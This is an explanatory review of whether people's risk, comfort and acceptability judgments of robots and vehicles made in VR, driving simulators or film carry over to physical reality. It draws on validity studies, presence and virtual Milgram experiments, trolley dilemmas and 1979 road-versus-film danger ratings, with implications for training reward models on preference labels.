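# Do human preference judgments made in simulation transfer to physical reality?

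## The question and how transfer is tested

Engineers who want a robot to move around people in a way those people like often collect their preferences in simulation first, because the physical version is expensive, dangerous, or not yet built. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset and stood in a simulated space with boxes on the floor. A small wheeled robot drove past each volunteer to a goal, then made the same trip by a different route. The volunteer clicked A or B to choose the better run, and repeated this for 25 pairs in all. The researchers then used these choices to train navigation policies. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that a machine uses to choose its actions.

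De Heuvel and colleagues trained and tested those policies entirely in simulation, but such policies are meant to run on physical robots among people who are not wearing headsets, in a hospital corridor for instance. Whether those people are happy with the result depends on whether the volunteers would have made the same choices with a real robot approaching them.

The question is whether people judge a robot or an automated vehicle the same way when they encounter it in a headset, in a driving simulator or on a screen as when they are in the same physical space as it (physical co-presence). The judgments come from real people viewing simulated scenes, not from simulated people.

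Researchers have relied on simulation without settling this question. *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler, 2026) reviews 33 experiments that used virtual, mixed or augmented reality to study social robots, which communicate with people through speech or gesture. It cites earlier work in which people behaved in virtual environments much as they do in physical ones. But in many of the 33 experiments, the researchers themselves expressed doubts about whether their findings would carry over, and in 15 the participants did not interact with the robot at all.

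### Risk, comfort and acceptability

Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges a situation to be, as opposed to its actual accident rate. Comfort is how pleasant or free from unease a person feels about the machine's behaviour. Acceptability is whether a person judges the behaviour good enough to allow or tolerate. These judgments can easily differ. A self-driving car that brakes in small jerks is uncomfortable without seeming dangerous, and a delivery robot that gives everyone three metres of clearance may be comfortable to be near but unacceptable to the hospital because it never completes its deliveries. Unlike the other two, acceptability implies a threshold at which mild dislike becomes rejection.

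The research literature does not always separate perceived safety from comfort. *Safe Spot* (2024), a paper on how people perceive four-legged robots, quotes a definition of perceived safety that includes both the danger a user perceives and the user's comfort, so a single score based on it cannot show which of the two changed. The paper also notes that people may feel unsafe when there is no physical risk. Peng, Horn and Madigan (2024), in *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, drew on a workshop with nine experts because existing research offered little on what influences comfort or how to describe and measure it.

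The judgments need to be measured separately because one may transfer to physical reality while another does not. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) reports a small example, though with different judgments. A system guided people through a repair, first online and later with a physical robot. Ratings of its helpfulness averaged 4.21 online and 4.60 in the physical study, which was not a statistically significant difference. Ratings of trust and competence fell significantly, from 5.74 to 4.87, and measuring only helpfulness would have missed this drop. The comparison is rough because the online figures came from an earlier study. The physical version also required people to handle wires and remember spoken instructions, and this harder task may partly explain the drop in trust.

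### Absolute and relative validity

Driving researchers faced the same problem long before robots were trained on human preferences, and their terms for it are still the best available. In *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, Blaauw (1982) had experienced and inexperienced drivers drive a straight road in both a stationary simulator and a car fitted with instruments. He assessed the simulator's absolute and relative validity. A measure has absolute validity if it takes the same values in simulation and in reality. It has relative validity if the differences between conditions are the same in both settings, even if the values are not. Speed control had good validity in both senses. Control of sideways position had good relative validity but lacked absolute validity, which Blaauw attributed to drivers being unable to feel sideways movement in the simulator.

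To illustrate the distinction with invented numbers, suppose people rate how dangerous a robot seems, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), as it passes them at three distances.

| Robot passes at | Physical robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.0 m | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 m | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Simulator X has relative validity without absolute validity. Every rating is one point too high, but the differences between ratings at different distances are exactly right. Simulator Y produces the same average rating as the physical robot but has neither kind of validity, because people in it rate the closest pass as less dangerous than the widest one. Absolute validity without relative validity is impossible, because if all the ratings match, so do the differences between them.

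Researchers disagree about how closely the gaps must match. Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2016) recount in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* that Blaauw originally required only that differences have the same order and direction, and that some later authors also required them to be the same size. A simulator with ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 would pass the first test but fail the second, because it shrinks a three-point gap to one point. In this report, relative validity means that the differences have the same direction and a similar size.

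Relative validity is enough for many purposes. A designer choosing between a wide pass and a close one needs to know which people prefer, and Simulator X ranks them correctly. Decisions that depend on a threshold need absolute validity. If people will accept anything rated 5 or below, they will accept the half-metre pass from the physical robot but reject it in Simulator X. Klüver and colleagues likewise argue that absolute validity is needed to find the moment when a driver-assistance system should intervene. Of the three judgments, acceptability is therefore the most vulnerable to a simple offset.

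### Reading the statistics

Real ratings are noisy, so researchers need a rule for deciding when two columns match. The common rule uses analysis of variance, which splits the variation in the ratings into parts. A main effect of setting means that ratings are higher or lower overall in one setting than in the other. An interaction between setting and condition means that the gaps between conditions depend on the setting. If researchers find no interaction, they conclude relative validity. If they also find no main effect of setting, they conclude absolute validity as well. The lack of a main effect is not enough on its own, because a simulator can have no main effect and still have an interaction, as Simulator Y would.

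Klüver and colleagues applied this rule on a large scale. They had 310 drivers follow a car at 90 km/h while doing chores such as tuning a radio or entering an address. Some drove on a German autobahn and the rest in one of five simulators at the carmaker Daimler. In the three simulators that did not move, drivers wandered more within their lane than on the road, and this offset accounted for 46 to 64 per cent of the variance, so absolute validity failed there. The simulators reproduced the ordering of the chores much better. For the time drivers took to finish a chore, the interaction was statistically significant (p < .001), but it explained so little of the variance that the researchers accepted relative validity anyway. That seems sensible, since even a trivial interaction becomes significant with enough people, but it means that applying the rule takes some judgment.

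The opposite error is more worrying. With too few participants, even a serious mismatch fails to reach significance, and a researcher who treats a non-significant result as evidence of validity will wrongly conclude that the simulator is valid. In *Establishing driving simulator validity*, Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024) searched the literature and found that most of the studies they included had made this inference. Many findings of "no difference" are therefore better read as failures to detect one. The paper recommends alternatives such as the equivalence test, which asks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

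### The same people or separate groups

A researcher can ask the same people to judge the machine in both settings (a within-subject design) or assign separate groups to simulation and reality (a between-subject design). Greenwald (1976) describes the tradeoff in *Within-Subjects Designs*. In a within-subject design, each participant serves as their own control, so a habitually nervous participant is nervous in both settings and does not distort the comparison. The design can therefore detect smaller differences with fewer people.

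Testing the same people in both settings can also detect changes in preference that cancel out in group averages. Suppose ten people switch from A to B when they move from headset to reality, and ten others switch from B to A. The averages stay the same, so a between-subject study would find perfect agreement. Only a study that follows individuals can detect the twenty changes. Some of those people might have switched anyway, so the researcher also needs to know the retest agreement, which is how often people give the same label when they see the same pair again in the same setting.

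When the same people judge both settings, the first can affect their judgments in the second. Greenwald distinguishes practice, sensitization (participants notice what the experimenter is varying and respond to that) and carry-over, where the effect of one treatment persists into the next. For example, a person who has just watched a virtual robot stop twenty times may be calmer when the physical one approaches. The standard remedy is to have half the participants start in each setting. Greenwald considers this only a partial solution, because carry-over may be stronger in one direction than in the other.

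Using separate groups avoids that problem but creates another, because people rate things against whatever comparison comes to mind. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, asked one online group how large the number −2 is and another how large 2 is, using a slider without visible numbers that recorded answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.37 for −2 and 1.58 for 2. Presumably nobody in either group believed that −2 is the larger number, but negative numbers brought a lower standard of comparison to mind. Something similar could happen with robots if people in a headset compare the robot with video games while people in the laboratory compare it with a vacuum cleaner, and the two groups might then give the same rating but mean different things by it.

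Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) appear to have encountered a version of this in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*. Their 28 participants guarded computer servers in two campus buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half walked around the buildings, while the other half steered a figure through a virtual twin, an on-screen simulation of the same buildings and robots. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .66). In interviews, however, people in the physical buildings tied their trust to the robots' physical presence and liked to check for themselves; one called the robots "glorified security cameras". People who used the simulation talked about whether the alerts had been accurate and tended to describe the robots as assistants.

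Neither finding is strong. With fourteen people in each group, an ordinary two-group test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller, so the study could have missed a sizeable gap in trust. The researchers who coded the interviews also knew which setting each transcript came from. Still, the result is a reason for caution, because people who give equal scores for different reasons may react differently the next time the robot changes.

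### Kinds of simulation

"Simulation" covers very different kinds of equipment. The cheapest is video on a flat screen, shown from above or from a bystander's position. It shows the path clearly but gives a poor sense of depth and size. Some screen simulations, such as the one Dallas and colleagues built, also let the viewer move around.

A virtual-reality headset replaces the whole visible scene and updates it as the head turns, so a robot can appear at its proper size and distance. It usually produces more presence, the sense of being in a simulated place and responding to its events as if they were real. Augmented reality leaves the viewer's actual surroundings visible and adds only the robot. Researchers sometimes use the term mixed reality only for versions that fit the virtual object more closely to the physical room. In the review by Helgert and colleagues, 20 of the 33 experiments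 used virtual reality, nine mixed reality and five augmented reality.

Driving simulators add a seat and controls, and the better ones add motion. The driver sits still in front of screens in a fixed-base simulator, while a moving-base simulator shifts and tilts the whole cabin. Daimler's moving-base simulator holds a full-size car body inside a dome that slides along a 12.5-metre rail. The rail is too short to reproduce the forces of motorway driving in full, so the simulator scales them down. Drivers in the study by Klüver and colleagues, which placed the car across the rail, felt 70 per cent of the sideways acceleration and 18 per cent of the acceleration forwards and back.

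*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon) covers 44 direct comparisons with on-road driving. The simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and produced non-valid results in a third, and the relationship between realism and validity was not straightforward. Part of the reason may be that validity depends more on what a simulator is used for than on the device itself. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of three display types in which the choice of display changed how people drove up to a speed-limit sign but made no significant difference at a stop sign. Evidence about driving performance can only hint at whether opinions transfer, so direct comparisons of judgments matter.

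### From clicks to a reward model

Each click on A or B yields a preference label, a record that a person preferred one of two shown behaviours. A reward model is a function fitted to such labels that scores behaviours, and engineers then use the scores to train the machine. The usual link between scores and clicks is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two behaviours, then

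P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose the model currently gives path A a score of 1.5 and path B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent of the time. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 per cent. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If volunteers choose A nine times in ten, the gap between the scores has to grow to about 2.2.

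Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If people preferred whichever path seemed less dangerous, Simulator X from the table would therefore produce the same labels as the physical robot despite its offset. Simulator Y would produce reversed labels, and a machine trained on them would learn to pass people closely. Preference labels therefore need something like relative validity, but not absolute validity. They also don't record whether either path was acceptable. A person who finds both paths intolerable still has to choose one, and the resulting label looks the same as one from someone who would have been happy with either.

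## Fear, obedience and moral choice in virtual scenes

Many people wearing a headset flinch at virtual threats even though they know nothing in front of them is real. This reaction is the main reason to expect judgments made in simulation to carry over to physical reality. If people step back from a virtual robot heading for their shins, their opinion of its route presumably also reflects how they would judge a real robot. Researchers have good evidence that people react physically, but it is much less clear that their judgments carry over too. The most useful experiments on this put people in frightening or morally difficult scenes that did not involve robots, and recorded both their physical reactions and their decisions.

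### The place illusion and the plausibility illusion

Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, divides presence into two illusions. The place illusion is the feeling of being in the place the display shows. The plausibility illusion is the feeling that the events there are really happening. A person can have both while knowing for certain that they are false. Slater argues that when both occur, people will respond realistically to what they see. *A Separate Reality* (2022), an update of that paper, states slightly more cautiously that people "tend to" respond realistically.

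The place illusion depends on how people use their bodies to look at things. In a room, turning your head changes the view, and bending down shows you the underside of the table. A headset that tracks the head reproduces this, so the brain's simplest conclusion is that it is in the place it sees. The illusion breaks if you lean in and see pixels. A video on a flat screen doesn't respond to the viewer's movements, so on this account it should produce little or no place illusion, however sharp the picture.

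Plausibility is harder to engineer. It depends on whether the scene reacts to the person, includes events that seem aimed at them, and fits what they know about such situations. *A Separate Reality* gives three examples. Participants in a study of violence in a bar objected that football fans would never drink in a bar decorated that way. Doctors seeing virtual patients complained that they could not read the computer screen on their virtual desk. Yet people being treated for a fear of heights accepted a whale swimming between office buildings without comment. Expertise seems to matter, so a warehouse worker may well find a simulated forklift less convincing than a student does.

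People can also respond realistically to things the designers never put in the scene. In a pilot study of a virtual rock concert, about half of the 20 participants perceived unpleasant behaviour in the crowd that nobody had programmed, such as men staring at them. Someone judging a virtual robot could similarly see a threat in a pause caused by a software delay.

The best practical argument for transfer comes from therapy. Clinicians have treated phobias for about 30 years by exposing patients to virtual versions of what they fear, and *A Separate Reality* argues that this could not work unless patients felt anxiety similar to what they feel in reality. The argument is reasonable for fear, but therapy only requires the virtual spider to be frightening enough. Its success does not establish the relative validity that an engineer needs when comparing two robot paths.

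### Measuring presence at the edge of a virtual pit

If presence produces realistic responses, researchers might be able to use presence scores to decide which simulations to trust. Most researchers measure presence by asking people about it, typically how strongly they felt that they were "there", or whether the scene seemed like somewhere they had visited rather than something they had seen. *A Separate Reality* cites a survey of over 1,200 papers on measuring presence, 86 per cent of which used subjective measures alone.

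Asking people about a feeling can create it. Slater once asked people how "colourful" their previous day had been, a notion he had made up. They answered readily, and their answers correlated with other items on the questionnaire. People in a headset may likewise never think about "being there" until a researcher asks about it.

Researchers can avoid rating scales by counting breaks in presence, the moments when the illusion fails, but they need people to report those moments or a bodily signal that reveals them. They can also show people the best version of a scene, downgrade it, and let them restore features such as a wide field of view until the original feeling returns. This resembles a colour-matching test, in which people adjust one colour until it matches another instead of rating how red it looks.

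In *Physiological Measures of Presence in Stressful Virtual Environments*, Meehan, Insko and colleagues (2002) tried to measure presence from the body's reactions. They reasoned that the more real a virtual scene seems, the more closely the body's reaction should resemble its reaction to the same scene in reality. Volunteers wearing a headset walked around an ordinary virtual room, then carried an object into a second room, where a walkway about 60 centimetres wide surrounded a six-metre drop into a furnished living room. The researchers subtracted each person's average heart rate in the first room from their average in the second, and did the same for skin conductance, which rises as the palms sweat.

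They ran three experiments. In one, ten people visited the pit twelve times over four days. In another, 52 people visited on two days, once with a real wooden ledge about four centimetres high under their feet, so that their toes could feel an edge. In the last, 33 people saw the pit at four different frame rates. A faulty sensor ruined the heart-rate data from the ten-person experiment. In each of the other two, heart rate was on average 6.3 beats per minute higher in the pit room. The ledge increased the rise from 4.9 beats to 7.6. Smoother motion also increased it, by 3.2 beats at 30 frames per second compared with 15. At the slowest rate, 10 frames per second, the reaction was unexpectedly strong, partly because people kept losing their balance.

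So the virtual drop frightened people, and more convincing versions frightened them more. But heart rate correlated only weakly with the presence people reported. The correlation was 0.27 in the frame-rate experiment and 0.03 in the ledge experiment. Even the higher figure means that one measure accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. Either at least one of the two is a poor measure of presence, or they measure different things.

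The experiment also had no real pit. Meehan and colleagues compared a dangerous virtual room with a safe one, so their results cannot establish absolute or relative validity. The paper's closest real-world benchmark is an earlier study of people with a fear of heights, whose heart rates rose by 13.4 beats per minute when they climbed to the second storey of a fire escape and looked down. Heart rates also rose in the dangerous virtual room, but the two studies differed in their participants, the height and the handrail.

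Some people refused to walk onto the ledge above the virtual drop and asked to stop, while a few walked straight out over the hole. The researchers remark that walking out takes most people, themselves included, a conscious effort of will. People can do it only because they know the laboratory floor is there. Someone can therefore be afraid of a virtual drop and still make a choice they would not make at a real one.

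Reactions were generally strongest on the first visit and weakened with repetition, though they never disappeared, even after twelve visits. People also get used to real heights, so this might have been ordinary habituation. But reported presence fell too, which suggests that the simulation may have become less convincing. The volunteers in the study by de Heuvel and colleagues judged 25 pairs of robot runs, so their last preference labels may reflect a calmer person, a less convincing robot, or both.

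A presence score would be most useful to engineers if the people who scored highest also gave judgments closest to the ones they give in reality. Testing this requires each person's presence score and their response to the physical situation, but the pit study had only the score. Matching scores may also not be enough, since people working with robots have reported equal presence while using different strategies.

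### Shocking a virtual stranger

Fear of heights is close to a reflex, so a harder test is whether people treat a virtual character as someone who matters. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. In one version, 65 per cent of 40 people continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Researchers can no longer run the experiment because of ethical objections to the deception and distress.

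Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, recreated Milgram's experiment without the deception. Participants sat in a Cave, a small room whose walls and floor serve as screens, and gave up to 20 "shocks" to a computer-generated woman. They all knew she was not real, and she did not look real. For 23 participants, she stayed visible and audible, and she protested more and more until she slumped forward near the end. The other 11 saw her only for a brief introduction and then read her answers as text, and she never protested.

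| | Visible learner (23 people) | Hidden learner (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Said they had wanted to stop | 12 | 1 |
| Median wait when she first fell silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Average heart rate at rest | 70 | 78 |
| Average heart rate at the end of the session | 78 | 79 |

The early exits are the most striking result but among the least well supported. If six people would have quit regardless of what they saw, all six would have been in the larger group by chance about 7 or 8 per cent of the time. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop said they knew Milgram's work well, although this knowledge made no significant difference in the analysis.

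The waiting times are harder to explain away. The instructions told participants to treat silence as a wrong answer and give the shock. Among participants who could see the woman, many waited when she stared at them and said nothing, one for 78 seconds, and eight read the question out again. Nobody in the group that couldn't see her repeated it. Participants had no reason to give a computer program a second chance unless some part of them was treating it as a person.

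Slater and colleagues conclude that people respond to such a scene as if it were real. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that people respond more strongly to a virtual woman who is visible and complains than to one who is hidden and does not. It had no real-world arm, and could not have had one. Milgram's own results are a poor substitute, because his actor shouted, banged on the wall and complained of a heart condition, and his volunteers thought they were hurting him. The obedience rates were still fairly close, with 17 of the 23 people in the visible group (74 per cent) giving every shock, compared with 65 per cent in Milgram's study. Slater and colleagues describe the virtual responses as similar to those in the original but less intense.

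Their interviews reveal a more serious problem for the transfer of judgments. Some participants said they could carry on only by repeatedly reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. They reacted physically to the woman's pain, but relied on knowing she wasn't real when deciding what to do. Slater and colleagues describe this as a conflict between explicit knowledge that the scene is fake and implicit knowledge that one's actions are causing harm.

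A rating scale does not specify whether people should answer from feeling or reasoning. When asked how dangerous a virtual robot is, one person may report the alarm they felt, while another may reason that it cannot hurt them. Factory workers judging a large automated vehicle have described a similar split, feeling unsafe while knowing they were safe. Comfort is probably the judgment closest to the bodily reaction. Acceptability leaves more room for reasoning, including the thought that the scene is not real.

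### The same dilemma in text and in virtual reality

Researchers can use moral dilemmas to check whether a stronger bodily response comes with a different decision. In the usual example, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and the participant can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Psychologists call sacrificing the one a utilitarian choice. According to one influential theory, emotion pushes people to refuse this choice and slower reasoning pushes them to accept it, so a more vivid and upsetting version should produce more refusals.

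In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) found that people made more utilitarian choices in interactive scenes than in written dilemmas, the reverse of what they had predicted. They gave the same people four dilemmas in both forms, in sessions an average of 102 days apart. Among the 34 people they analysed, the average share of utilitarian choices was 76 per cent in text and 95 per cent in the interactive version. The interactive scenes also produced larger skin-conductance responses, even after the researchers allowed for general differences between reading and watching.

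The order of the sessions mattered. Of the 19 people who read the text first, 11 became more utilitarian in the interactive session and none became less so. Of the 15 who started with the interactive scenes, four were more utilitarian there and one was less so, not a significant difference. Greenwald described this carry-over problem, and it persisted even with more than three months between sessions. Most participants still remembered something of their earlier decisions, but those who remembered more were not more consistent.

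The "virtual reality" equipment was also only an ordinary 30-inch monitor and a joystick. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used a headset and a nastier dilemma, in which the only way to stop the train is to push a large man off a footbridge. Different people saw each version.

| | Text: pushing is acceptable | Text: I would push | Headset: pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 psychology students | 20% | 10% | 70% |
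| 60 members of the public | 10% | 10% | 63% |

This difference is very large, and it is in the same direction as the one Patil and colleagues found. Heart rates rose by just over five beats per minute in the headset version of the dilemma and barely changed in the text version. But within each group, a larger rise did not predict whether a person would sacrifice the man.

It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the headset, because people wearing it also heard a voice suggest pushing the man and tell them to do it now if they were going to. They had also just done a warm-up task of pushing a virtual object. To test whether the joystick itself might encourage pushing, Francis and colleagues gave 40 more people text dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard. The device made no difference, but this check did not cover the voice or the warm-up. Patil and colleagues had a similar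 problem, because their participants judged whether an action was appropriate in the text dilemmas but had to act in the virtual scenes.

Not all such experiments find a gap. Patil and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, which used a headset, where about 90 per cent of people made the utilitarian choice when they could divert a train. Older text surveys had found similar results.

All of these experiments compare one medium with another. They show that the way researchers present a dilemma can change people's answers, so simulated judgments may not be stable. They cannot show which answer is closer to what people would do on a real bridge. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of this literature, points out that researchers cannot ethically reproduce such scenarios in real life, and that this is a large part of the appeal of doing them virtually. For the same reason, researchers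 cannot check the virtual results against real behavior.

### A choice about live mice

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared a real decision with a hypothetical one. In a laboratory, 192 Ghent University students each saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never actually delivered a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

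In the written version, 34 per cent of students declined to redirect the shock, compared with only 16 per cent in the laboratory. Students who had been more willing to sacrifice one for many in ten standard written dilemmas beforehand were more likely to press the button in the written mouse dilemma, but not significantly more likely to press the real one. The laboratory finding is less secure than it sounds, because the relationship ran in the same direction in both groups and only about 30 students declined in the laboratory, which leaves little variation to predict. Colman, Gold and Pulford also objected in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the experiment was not the first of its kind, since they had made such comparisons some years earlier.

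The students in the laboratory also partly doubted that the mouse would be shocked. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they averaged 55 per cent, so a typical participant was close to undecided. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and the results held up when the researchers accounted for scepticism. The students were still less certain that their choice was harmless than the participants in the virtual Milgram study, who all knew that nobody would suffer.

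This is the only experiment described here that compared a hypothetical choice with one that participants had reason to think was real, and it did not include a virtual version. People made more utilitarian choices when the choice seemed real, and also when they used headsets or monitors, so virtual reality may move people towards their real behaviour, or past it. The share of utilitarian choices rose by 18 percentage points in the laboratory and by 50 or more with the headset on the footbridge, but the dilemmas and prompts differed. Bostyn and colleagues say that no benchmark study exists to show that choices in virtual reality differ from written ones because they are more lifelike.

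Students' answers to the written dilemmas predicted how they felt about the real decision, but were a poor guide to whether they would press the button. Those who had been more willing to sacrifice one for many on paper were less uncomfortable in the laboratory and doubted their decision less. This is awkward for engineers who train robots on human preferences, because preference labels record only the choice.

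## Danger ratings on a road and from a film of it

Researchers cannot put people on a real footbridge above a runaway train, but they can ask drivers how dangerous an ordinary road seems and ask other people to judge the same road from a film. Two researchers at Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory did this in the 1970s. They published the rank of every place people judged, so readers can still check how closely the road and film rankings match.

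### The 1979 experiment

In *Design and Validation of a Driving Simulator for Use in Perceptual Studies* (1979), Watts and Quimby chose 45 points along a 16-mile route. Sixty members of the public drove the route in their own cars at their usual speed. At each point a tone sounded, and the driver rated the chance of an accident or near miss from 0 (no chance) to 10 (a good chance).

Ten other people, all non-research employees of the laboratory, rated the same points from a half-hour film. They sat in the body of a Mini, with its engine and rear section removed, and faced a screen that covered 60 degrees of their view. Loudspeakers played the recorded road and engine noise, and a vibrator shook the car in time with it. The viewers could not control where the car went or how fast.

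Watts and Quimby ranked the 45 points for each person from safest to most dangerous, then added up the ranks within each group to get one ranking from the road and one from the film. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.78, on a scale where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

The largest disagreement was over a pedestrian crossing. Film viewers ranked it the second most dangerous of the 45 points, while drivers on the road put it near the middle, 21st from the safe end. Watts and Quimby suggest this happened because a pedestrian was about to cross when the camera car came past, whereas hardly anyone used the crossing during the road trials. If so, the viewers were judging a more dangerous situation, and the mismatch has little to do with film as a medium. It does show a weakness of recordings, because one pedestrian's timing affected every viewer's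 rating, while the sixty drivers each met different traffic.

Another point shifted almost as far in the opposite direction, ranking 15th in the film and 37th on the road, and Watts and Quimby do not explain why.

### From a correlation to pairs of places

A reward model learns from pairs, so the useful figure is how often the two groups put a pair of places in the same order. A standard method converts the correlation of 0.78, which is not itself a percentage of pairs, into this figure. It assumes that the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the formulas.

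The first step is to find the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, r, from the Spearman correlation. In large samples,

Spearman = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2).

Rearranging gives r = 2 × sin(π × 0.78/6) = 2 × sin(0.408), or about 0.79.

The next step is to find Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order:

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r) = (2/π) × 0.918, or about 0.58.

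If there are no ties, the two shares add up to 1, so the share in the same order is (1 + 0.58)/2, or about 79 per cent. Two unrelated rankings would agree on 50 per cent.

The ranks that Watts and Quimby published can be used to check this by counting. The 45 points form 990 pairs, of which 779, again 79 per cent, are in the same order in both rankings. Another 206 are reversed, and 5 are tied in one of the rankings. The crossing is in 23 of the reversed pairs, but leaving it out raises the agreement only to 80 per cent.

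Pairing each of the ten points that drivers on the road ranked safest with each of the ten they ranked most dangerous gives 100 pairs, and film viewers put all of them in the same order as the drivers did. The reversals therefore all involve places that were closer together in the road ranking. This is reassuring for an engineer who wants to rule out terrible behaviour, but less so for one choosing between two reasonable routes past a pedestrian, where the differences are small.

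The 79 per cent is an estimate of how well preference labels would transfer if people always preferred the place they had rated as less dangerous. Nobody in the experiment compared two places or said which they preferred.

### Group averages and individual labels

The 79 per cent also comes from comparing two group rankings, and groups can agree much more closely than their members do because averaging removes a lot of individual variation. Suppose a person's rating of a place is a value that everyone shares plus a private deviation, that the two vary equally, and that watching a film instead of driving makes no difference. The average ratings of 60 drivers and 10 film viewers would then correlate at about 0.95 and put 89 per cent of pairs of places in the same order. The ratings of one driver and one viewer picked at random would correlate at only 0.5 and agree on 67 per cent of pairs.

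Deviations of this size are realistic. Charlton, Starkey and colleagues (2014), in *What's the Risk?*, had 69 people sit in a car in front of a screen and rate the danger of filmed New Zealand roads on a scale from 1 to 10. At the place with the highest average rating, 6.68, individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2.6. The average ratings of 13 of the places had a standard deviation of about 1.6.

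Some stretches of road appeared twice in the film. The group's average rating for one of these was almost the same both times (2.45 and 2.54), but one person's rating changed by 3.71 points.

If such deviations come from passing moods or inattention, people will contradict themselves even when they see the same film twice. If the deviations come from lasting differences in taste, a person could give the same labels in a car and in front of a film while disagreeing with everyone else. Watts and Quimby used different people in the two settings, so their data cannot distinguish these cases.

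A reward model fitted to labels from many people mostly learns what those labels have in common, so the group ranking is a reasonable guide to whether the model will transfer. But a robot that adapts to one person needs that person's own labels to transfer, and the 1979 experiment provides no evidence on whether they do.

### Weaknesses of the 1979 comparison

Watts and Quimby concluded that their simulator was realistic enough for studying drivers' perception. They relied partly on the correlation being significant at the 0.1 per cent level, which shows only that it was very unlikely to be zero. With 45 places, a correlation of about 0.48 would also have reached that level, yet only two-thirds of pairs of places would then be in the same order in both sets of ratings. An equivalence test requires researchers to decide in advance how much disagreement they will tolerate, which Watts and Quimby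 did not do.

Ranking also discards how high the ratings were, so the result is evidence only about the order of the places. Order is only part of relative validity, and it cannot establish absolute validity.

The groups also differed greatly in size and makeup. Watts and Quimby chose the sixty drivers to match the national mix of drivers by age and sex, while the ten viewers were colleagues from other parts of the laboratory. They considered ten enough because all the viewers saw identical traffic, but ratings also vary between people, so an average of ten is fairly noisy. Noise and differences in traffic both lower a correlation, so film and road ratings may match better than 0.78 suggests. Using laboratory staff rather than the public as viewers could have raised or lowered the correlation.

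The drivers also had some control over the danger they were rating. They could make a blind bend safer by slowing down before the tone sounded, while the film viewers could not change the speed of the camera car.

### Skin conductance during filmed hazards

In another test, Watts and Quimby showed the sixty people who had driven the route a different film, which included 14 hazardous incidents, some of them staged. The viewers moved a lever to show how much danger they saw while electrodes on their fingers measured skin conductance. Both measures rose most, on average, when a car pulled out of a side turning into the camera car's path. Watts and Quimby ranked the 14 incidents by each measure, and the rankings correlated at 0.78.

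This correlation is the same number as before, but here it compares two rankings that both came from people watching the film. It shows that their ratings rose along with their bodily reactions, not that either would have been the same on a road.

*Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* (Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues, 2021) compared bodily reactions in the two settings. Twenty-eight people drove a real car on a private track and, some weeks later, a moving-base simulator of the same track. In both, the researchers sent a one-metre-wide gym ball into their path as they drove at 60 km/h. In the real car, the drivers' heart rate was about five beats per minute higher when the ball appeared than at the same spot without it. Heart rate did not rise in the simulator, and skin conductance also rose only in the real car.

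Everyone in this group had met the ball on the track before driving the simulator, so Gemonet and colleagues also tested 13 people who drove only the simulator. The heart rate difference remained when these drivers were compared with those in the car, but the difference in skin conductance was no longer significant. When there was no ball, the bodily measures were similar in the car and the simulator. The simulator was therefore least lifelike at the moment of danger, when a judgment of risk matters most. The experiment did not include danger ratings, so people might still have judged the ball equally dangerous in both.

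### Drivers, passengers and viewers in New Zealand

The closest modern equivalent of the 1979 study is another part of Charlton and colleagues' work. They had 14 people drive a 180-kilometre route past 13 of the filmed places, and most completed it. The drivers gave spoken ratings on the same scale as the people in the simulator. Across the 13 places, the average road and simulator ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.79, which converts to 79 per cent of pairs, the same as in the 1979 study. This close match is partly luck, because with only 13 places the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9.

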